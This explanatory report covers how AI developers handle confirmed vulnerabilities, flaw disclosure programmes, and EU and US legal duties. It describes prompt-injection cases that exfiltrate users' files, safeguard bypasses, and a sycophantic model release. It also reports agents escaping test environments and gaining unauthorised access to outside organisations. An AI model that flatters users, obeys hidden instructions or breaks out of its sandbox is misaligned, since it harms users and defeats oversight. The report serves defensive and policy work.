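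The critics disagree about who should make such decisions. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that the government should decide, because a referee can't also play for one of the teams. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would not give full control to either the government or the companies, and wants a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability. She also suggests assessing each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, because companies are under heavy commercial pressure to rush any check just before a release.

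The fix also had a drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use other models. If she is right about what the bypass revealed, the new classifier made defenders' work harder and gave them little protection. Anthropic called the technique a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work, so it seems to have accepted this drawback mainly to get its product back.

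### Reasons for leaving a finding open

Developers usually keep a product running when they learn of a vulnerability. They tend to give one of a few reasons, some much better than others.

Low severity is a good reason to leave a vulnerability open if somebody has assessed the severity. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the behaviour of a planned GPT-4o update was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Its other evaluations and a small user trial looked good, so OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, and it later admitted that the release had been the wrong call. The testers' doubts were too vague to count as a confirmed finding, but they justified a delay of a few days to build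 a test. Instead, OpenAI treated the lack of a bad result as evidence that the problem was small.

A developer may also reply that the behaviour is intended. Moussouris made this argument on Anthropic's behalf, and it is persuasive when it comes to fixing code. But Anthropic had built Fable to refuse security reviews, and the researchers got much the same result by asking differently. This is a vulnerability, though probably a minor one, because the model did something its developer meant to prevent. A developer who thinks the behaviour is harmless should change the rule. If it keeps the rule and calls each failure intended, nobody can tell which of its other rules it means to enforce.

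Some developers leave the problem to their users. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions in invisible text, which an attacker could place in an email or a calendar invitation. Google declined to fix this because it regarded the attack as social engineering, which works by deceiving a person. That reason is weak when the person cannot see the text.

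A similar problem arose with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's file-handling assistant. In October 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first rejected the report as out of scope, then accepted it. It launched Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, and within two days the security company PromptArmor showed that much the same attack worked there. Anthropic had advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Keeping sensitive files away is useful, but it rules out many of the tasks people would want such a product for. Watching for suspicious actions requires ordinary users to recognise a prompt injection as it happens, which even specialists can find difficult.

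Responsibility can also pass to a supplier. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found he could bypass the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and change its age rating. Microsoft kept it available and said it had internal channels for investigating such concerns. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, and CNBC reported within days that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Although Microsoft could not retrain OpenAI's model, it could have filtered prompts and changed the age rating from the start.

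The claim that no fix is known is often true of prompt injection as a class, and sometimes of a single finding. A missing fix explains why a finding is still open, but it doesn't justify leaving the product unchanged. The mail assistant's company can't make its model ignore every hidden instruction, but it can stop nearly all the leaks in MA-014 with a few lines of ordinary code. A developer with neither a fix nor an effective way to limit the harm has to weigh withdrawal against the expected harm. A decision to accept the risk that mentions only the missing fix omits this comparison.

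Finally, a developer may point out that its rivals have the same vulnerability. This is a reasonable argument against withdrawing a product if the harm comes from information an attacker could get elsewhere. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". It was Anthropic's best argument in the Fable case. The argument fails for prompt injection because the victims are the product's own users, who are no safer if a competitor's mail assistant also leaks files. Rivals may not even share the vulnerability. When FireTail tried its hidden text on six assistants, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable along with Gemini, but ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot resisted it.

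## Reports from outside researchers and disclosure to others

Outsiders found many of the vulnerabilities described so far, including the Fable 5 bypass, ShadowLeak in ChatGPT and the file theft in Claude Cowork. A company can fix such a vulnerability only if the report reaches someone able to act on it. Other companies whose products share the vulnerability also need to hear about it.

### How a report should travel

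Suppose an outside researcher independently discovers the MA-014 attack on Friday 6 November, three days before the mail assistant's company puts its narrow block in place. The researcher first needs to know where to report it. A company can publish this in a security.txt file, a short text file at a standard place on its website. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and its disclosure policy, and has an expiry date so that people know when a copy is out of date.

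Someone at the company should then acknowledge the report within a stated time. In the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, Anthropic promises to do this within three business days, which here would mean by 11 November. The company should also tell the researcher that a hired tester reported the same attack on 3 November. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and under a rule like that a researcher may suspect that "we already knew" is an excuse not to pay. The date on the tracker entry would help to settle this. The duplicate report is still useful because it shows that two people found the attack within days of each other, which means an attacker could probably find it too.

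Next, the two sides agree on how long the company has to fix the problem before the researcher publishes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets out the timetable Anthropic follows when it finds flaws in other people's software. Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released. Thirty days from 6 November is 6 December, which is also the company's own deadline. If the company needs longer, it should ask before that date and explain why. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also limits how long a developer can delay publication.

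During those 30 days, the company also has to tell others about the attack. Hospitals that use the assistant should hear immediately what the attack can do and how to limit it, but they don't need its wording. The model's supplier and the makers of other mail assistants need the wording to test their own products. The researcher should have a chance to attack the fix before publication. Brave did this with Perplexity's Comet browser and found within a day that the first fix was incomplete.

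### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Software companies have worked roughly this way for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports since 1988. In an August 2026 essay, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, wrote that the center arranges fixes among all the affected vendors and then publishes an advisory. Researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months, but they could still tell affected companies privately, and no vendor could suppress the finding indefinitely. *FLARE-AI* cites research that found disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster.

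Publishing a software flaw protects users partly because they often have to install the patch themselves. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, since the developer changes it for everyone at once. Publication still helps deployers judge a supplier and lets outsiders see how long a fix took. *FLARE-AI* points out that users often can't tell which version of a hosted system they have, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has fixed it. This can make it hard to prove afterwards that the flaw existed, so researchers should keep dated logs from the beginning.

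Publishing a jailbreak can also do more harm than publishing a software flaw, because anyone can copy the text and try it on other models. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that broke well-defended models tended to break weaker ones too. A developer that fixes its own model quickly and agrees to publication may therefore expose the customers of slower rivals. Waiting for a fix doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models, since copies people have already downloaded stay unpatched. Terrorists are among those who might use a published jailbreak. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a report that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks.

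A reasonable compromise is to publish which models were affected, what kind of harm was possible, and the dates of the report and fix, but to share the prompts and outputs only with developers and government testers. MA-014 needs less secrecy once the confirmation screen is working, because attacks with hidden text are already well known and the screen doesn't depend on the attack's wording.

Telling every affected company doesn't guarantee that they will all act. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes an earlier case in which researchers warned several vendors that an invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time.

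### What 264 vendors accept

The same paper mainly studies AI vendors' disclosure policies. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh took the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and removed duplicates, which left 264 companies. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 policies, coded them by hand, and used archived versions to trace changes up to August 2025.

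Of the companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. The policies of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. Among companies that provide models, the share was 48%.

Policies that mentioned AI often covered some kinds of flaw and excluded others:

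| Type of flaw | Times policies included it | Times policies excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies thus tend to accept reports of flaws that break a conventional security rule, whether or not AI is involved, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Only 5% of the 264 accept reports about content problems such as toxicity, discrimination and misinformation. These problems account for 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving the vendors, although the incident database relies heavily on news stories and so probably over-represents them. The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were that the flaws had no demonstrable impact on security (eight companies) and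 that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies mentioned poor reproducibility, and two said they could not patch the flaws.

A policy that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that the company would reject a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, even though its policy didn't mention AI. The survey also measured what companies promised, not how they handled the reports they received.

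### Current terms at five large developers

Several developers have changed their programmes since the survey. These are the main routes for reporting a jailbreak as of mid-2026:

| Developer | Route | Top payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private programme for universal biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | Agreement required |
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme for universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Agreement required, even for fixed jailbreaks |
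| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | None | No agreement; the researcher coordinates the timing of publication |
| Google | Feedback tools inside its products | None | No agreement |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | None | No programme terms |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | None | No programme terms |

OpenAI now accepts more kinds of reports than it did at the time of the survey, when it sent reports about model behaviour to a separate channel that offered no rewards. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injections against its agents. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, and a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The threshold excludes flukes, but it would also exclude an attack like MA-014, which succeeds 3% of the time. OpenAI says it may consider other flaws case by case,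 but a better rule would consider how easily an attacker can repeat the attempt.

In July OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and raised the top payment from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions and free access to its latest model with the classifiers running. Anthropic judges submissions at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, including one Anthropic has already fixed.

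Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it started after the Fable 5 suspension, is much more open than its biology programme. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the date, and report it to other developers. They think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. Pressure probably explains the timing, but a leaked method could do the most irreversible harm in biology, so there is also a safety reason for stricter terms there.

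Gleave and Barton-Cooper also tried Google's feedback tools. They could label an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A form for legal complaints did not guarantee action. They found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which an engineer would need to fix it. *FLARE-AI* found that Google's bounty did cover three of four categories of prompt attack, excluding only those that produce forbidden content.

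Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and xAI may have read the report and acted on it without answering. Its Grok 4.5 model resisted the biological jailbreaks that FAR.AI had found in Grok 4.3, so the company was strengthening at least some safeguards. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait, send the report again or warn someone else.

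Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers an open form for universal biological jailbreaks, and the company's security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. The essay's claim that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report a biological jailbreak is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. However, these routes are much less clear about replies, publication or legal protection than the cybersecurity programme is.

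### Why developers restrict reports

Developers have a good reason to keep a new jailbreak confidential, as the public jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. One argument for keeping the method secret even after a fix is that it may still work on other models. But that is also a reason to tell other developers promptly, and it is unclear whether participants in the private bounties are allowed to.

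Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This would keep most of the safety benefit of confidentiality. It is less clear how many researchers the current terms deter. The essay's evidence is mostly critical comments on the forum Hacker News, including one from a person interested in the field who thought signing was "a lot to ask".

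Developers can also reasonably worry about the number of weak reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how AI-written submissions burden the people who maintain open-source software. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which manages identifiers for software flaws, participants described rising workloads at every stage from sorting reports to fixing flaws. Both sources concern ordinary software. The best evidence about AI models comes from the DEF CON exercise on OLMo, where most reports failed the judges' quick checks. A company can manage this problem while still accepting outside reports. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, requires a working demonstration and may reject theoretical reports that a scanner or an AI system wrote.

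Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty for a different reason. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which payments for individual bugs do not suit. That is largely true of jailbreaks as a class, since UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, but less true of individual techniques. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some defences can block a whole group of jailbreaks based on a few examples, and Anthropic had a classifier against the Fable 5 bypass within 18 days. Even if Google is right about payments, it would benefit from a channel where researchers can describe a method and get an answer.

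Money may also influence which flaws outsiders look for. Longpre (2025) said in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that Google had paid researchers $12 million for software flaws the previous year. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* put Google's total payments for flaws in its AI products at just over $430,000. The two figures cover different periods and products, but they suggest that researchers who need to earn a living have more reason to look for conventional software flaws than for flaws in AI products.

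Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They cite a warning from legal scholars, as well as OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting developers' liability. This evidence shows that companies care about liability, but not that any company ignored a particular report because of it.

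### Standard reports and legal protection

According to Longpre, people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media before somebody else does. He and 33 co-authors made three proposals for changing this in a 2025 paper. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposals.

The first is a standard flaw report that would list the system, the time, the policy that the behaviour violates and the steps to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's output, the researcher would add how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts, which should reduce reports based on one odd answer.

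Under the second proposal, developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, offer rewards and protect researchers legally. Researchers need legal protection because testing a model can break its terms of use. A ban on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection could, if read broadly, cover ordinary safety research, and asking for harmful outputs usually violates a developer's usage policy. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In the study of 264 vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of other policies.

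How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on its wording. Anthropic promises not to pursue good-faith researchers under its security policy, but it alone decides who acted in good faith, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who emails Anthropic a jailbreak therefore cannot be sure that the promise applies. Longpre and Appel want companies to refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. However, a company's promise would not bind a prosecutor or another company. A safe harbour should also protect the researcher's account, because safety testing looks much like misuse and can trigger a ban. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite no lawsuit against anyone for reporting a jailbreak, so the legal danger may be smaller than researchers fear, but uncertainty can still discourage someone who has no lawyer.

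The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to every affected company, and set a publication date. For sensitive flaws, it would also handle developers' requests for more time. This would help most with a jailbreak that works on several models, because no single developer should decide when its competitors' customers are exposed.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of many recipients

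FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, puts parts of these proposals into practice. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven questions on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

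A researcher using FLARE-AI fills in one form with up to 30 questions, six of them required. The tool shows only the questions relevant to the case, then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the affected systems, and the researcher chooses among them. At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

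One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if it deserves action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. The specialists can also issue a CVE identifier.

That review could save a lot of work. Suppose researchers submit 100 reports, of which ten are sound, and each concerns 12 developers. If every report goes straight to every developer, the developers do 1,200 reviews in total. If a coordinator screens the 100 reports first and passes on the ten sound ones, the developers do 120 reviews, for a total of 220. A tool that makes reports easier to send without screening them could give developers more grounds for their complaint about weak reports. Security researchers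 who tried early versions of FLARE-AI also warned that many slight variations of one prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that detects similar reports.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also want a body that grades jailbreaks and hosts shared examples for training classifiers, which would have to store dangerous material and protect it. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its developers have tested whether researchers can use the form, but leave its effect on reporting to future work.

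### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gleave and Barton-Cooper urge the companies to use it heavily to share jailbreaks and mitigations, and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others, or how quickly.

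*FLARE-AI* finds little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, though private sharing would leave few public traces. Google released models with a data-extraction flaw that OpenAI had already patched, which suggests that warnings have at least sometimes failed to arrive or to prompt a fix. Developers have a commercial reason not to share, since a competitor could use news of a jailbreak against them.

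The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks its members shared each quarter and the median time from the first report of a jailbreak until the other members heard about it. Neither figure would reveal how an attack works. An outside tester could try a sample of the shared jailbreaks on every member's models to see whether the warnings had led to fixes.

If the mail assistant's company is not a member of the Forum, it can write to other makers of mail assistants or ask CERT/CC to contact them. It should do so well before 6 December, because a competitor that first hears of the attack on publication day will have had no time to build a block.

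## What the law requires once a developer knows

The mail assistant's company confirmed MA-014 on 5 November, and its own policy gives it until 6 December to fix the leak. Most laws written for AI require a developer to act once a model has harmed somebody or its risk has become unacceptable. Few would set a deadline, or require anything else, just because the developer has confirmed a vulnerability and left it open. Laws on product security, medical devices and banking come closer to requiring action in that case.

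### The most advanced models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers (the Act calls them "providers") of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risk arises from a model's most powerful capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The supplier of the mail assistant's model may therefore have duties under Article 55, but the company that built the assistant does not.

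Article 55 requires these developers to attack their own models and document the results, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It sets no deadline for fixing a finding. It covers only systemic risks, so developers have no duty under it to act on a jailbreak that only makes a model rude.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. By April 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.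 A developer that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in a signatory's model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what the developer has promised to do. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (Measure 5.1). If the jailbreak seriously weakens the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report on the model within a "reasonable" time. It must send the update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving it (Measure 7.6). If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer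 must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead (Measure 4.2).

The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards, but it can keep selling a model with an open jailbreak if it can defend the overall risk. A narrow jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 might not require an updated report. The developer must still describe the limitations of its safeguards in its reports and, with a few exceptions, update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. A serious open finding should therefore reach the AI Office eventually.

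The code also protects some outside testers. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of them (Measure 3.5). A developer can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. A developer could often make that argument about a jailbreak that still works on other companies' models.

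Commitment 9 sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then updates unresolved reports at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must also explain which safeguards failed and describe any related near misses. Samwald and colleagues warn that this information may have been lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident, so a developer needs to keep records of findings before harm occurs.

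### How the AI Office has begun to enforce the rules

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, though models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require mitigations, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

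Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin’s *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

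The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers say it therefore doesn't cover such incidents. The exemption is still in the amended text, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Article 55 also refers to systemic risks from a model's development. The exemption matters less for ordinary red-team findings, since a vulnerability found before release usually remains after release, when the Act clearly applies.

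The AI Office may not be able to check many findings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the unit that oversees these models is small and that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to help it.

### EU rules triggered by a reported weakness

Two other parts of the AI Act come closer to requiring developers to fix an open finding. One, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans developers from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

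According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers should take reasonable corrective measures when somebody observes or reports a way around the safeguards. A red-team report of a working jailbreak would probably count, even if no victim had come forward. What is reasonable depends partly on how the developer distributes the system, for example as an open-weight model. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairs. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

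The other part covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The tool for scoring CVs in David C's example would be one. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its results by exploiting vulnerabilities, as a candidate does by hiding instructions in a CV. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform the organisations that use it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must investigate and tell the authorities.

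A confirmed prompt injection could trigger a duty to act before it harms anyone. It is harder to say how much resistance to attack the law demands, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures appropriate to the risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

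These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys that EU safety rules already cover. Most systems sold before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Once the rules apply, developers will also have to report serious incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, ten for a possible death and two for a widespread infringement.

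### Whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" and to repair those that emerge later "without delay". Under the Act, an open finding is enough to create a duty. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly, have a policy for coordinated disclosure and give users a contact for reports. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

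MA-014 would almost certainly count as an exploitable vulnerability, which the Act defines as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Anyone could send the fifty emails the attack requires. The assistant must also be a product as the Act defines the term. An app that relies on the company's own servers qualifies, but a service that people use only through a website may not.

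It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a weakness that harms third parties, but its security requirements mostly protect data and systems. A jailbreak that gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot damages neither, which is also why it scores zero under CVSS, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. The Act probably does cover a jailbreak that makes an agent run malicious code or reveal another customer's data.

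A strict reading that treated all prompt injection as one "known exploitable vulnerability" would also stop anyone from selling an email assistant in the EU after December 2027. The Act leaves room to avoid this, because manufacturers apply the requirement based on a risk assessment of their product. Applying it to each finding separately makes more sense, and Sinha and colleagues suggest tracking findings the same way. The company would then have to fix MA-014 before selling the product, but could manage the wider problem with layers of defence.

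Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that a malicious actor is actively exploiting, even in older products. If the mail assistant's company searched its logs on 7 November and found that an attacker had used MA-014 to steal a file, it would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, by 8 November, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, by 10 November. The final report would be due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation became available. The narrow block was ready on 9 November, so the report would be due on 23 November. The company would also have to tell the affected users.

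If the file contained personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would also apply. The company would have to tell the customer responsible for the data without undue delay, and that customer would have 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Neither law requires a report about MA-014 without evidence of an attack, however long it stays open. A company that never searches its logs would therefore have less to report, although the GDPR requires it to test its security measures regularly.

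### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A confirmed jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm does not qualify.

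SB 53 can still indirectly require a developer to act on an open finding. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If a company's framework says it will retest every fix within 30 days and it fails to do so, it breaks the law and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave deadlines out of their frameworks.

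New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. As a result, the law focuses more on disclosing problems than on fixing them.

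President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It offers developers a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, which *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as a joint effort with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse covers flaws in ordinary software, so a developer that learns of a jailbreak in its own model has no duty under the order. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to stop access to Fable 5, which shows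 that it can act on an open finding without any law written for AI.

### The Federal Trade Commission and known flaws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It has used this power for years against companies that left known security flaws open. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of several failures, including having no process for receiving and handling vulnerability reports from outside researchers.

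The FTC's case against the credit agency Equifax involved a fix that nobody checked. In March 2017 Equifax was warned about a critical flaw in software it used. Its security team ordered staff to patch every affected system within 48 hours, but nobody made sure that they had. A tracker entry marked "patch ordered" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown whether the systems were patched. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC and other authorities.

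The FTC sometimes acts before any data is stolen. In January 2022 it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against Log4Shell or similar known vulnerabilities. A company can also be liable for deception if it advertises its assistant as secure while its own tracker lists a serious finding that hasn't been fixed.

The commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Regulators may therefore read internal records of findings that their writers never expected to leave the company. The investigation has not established that either company broke the law.

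### Negligence

People who suffer harm can also sue. In most US states, someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. The failure to take reasonable care is much easier to prove if the company knew about the vulnerability, because it can't say that the danger was unforeseeable.

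Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of harm multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

For MA-014, the narrow block costs users about $440 per leak prevented. A developer that left it out would fail the test if the average leak did more than $440 of harm, which a leaked medical record could easily do. Switching off all file sending to new outside addresses costs ten times as much, so a developer could reasonably decide not to impose that on most businesses, but might have to impose it on hospitals. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, and they may decide that a victim can't recover purely financial losses. But the test explains why a cheap temporary limit matters so much legally when a full fix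 is months away.

Few courts have applied these rules to AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case did not produce a final ruling on what the company should have done.

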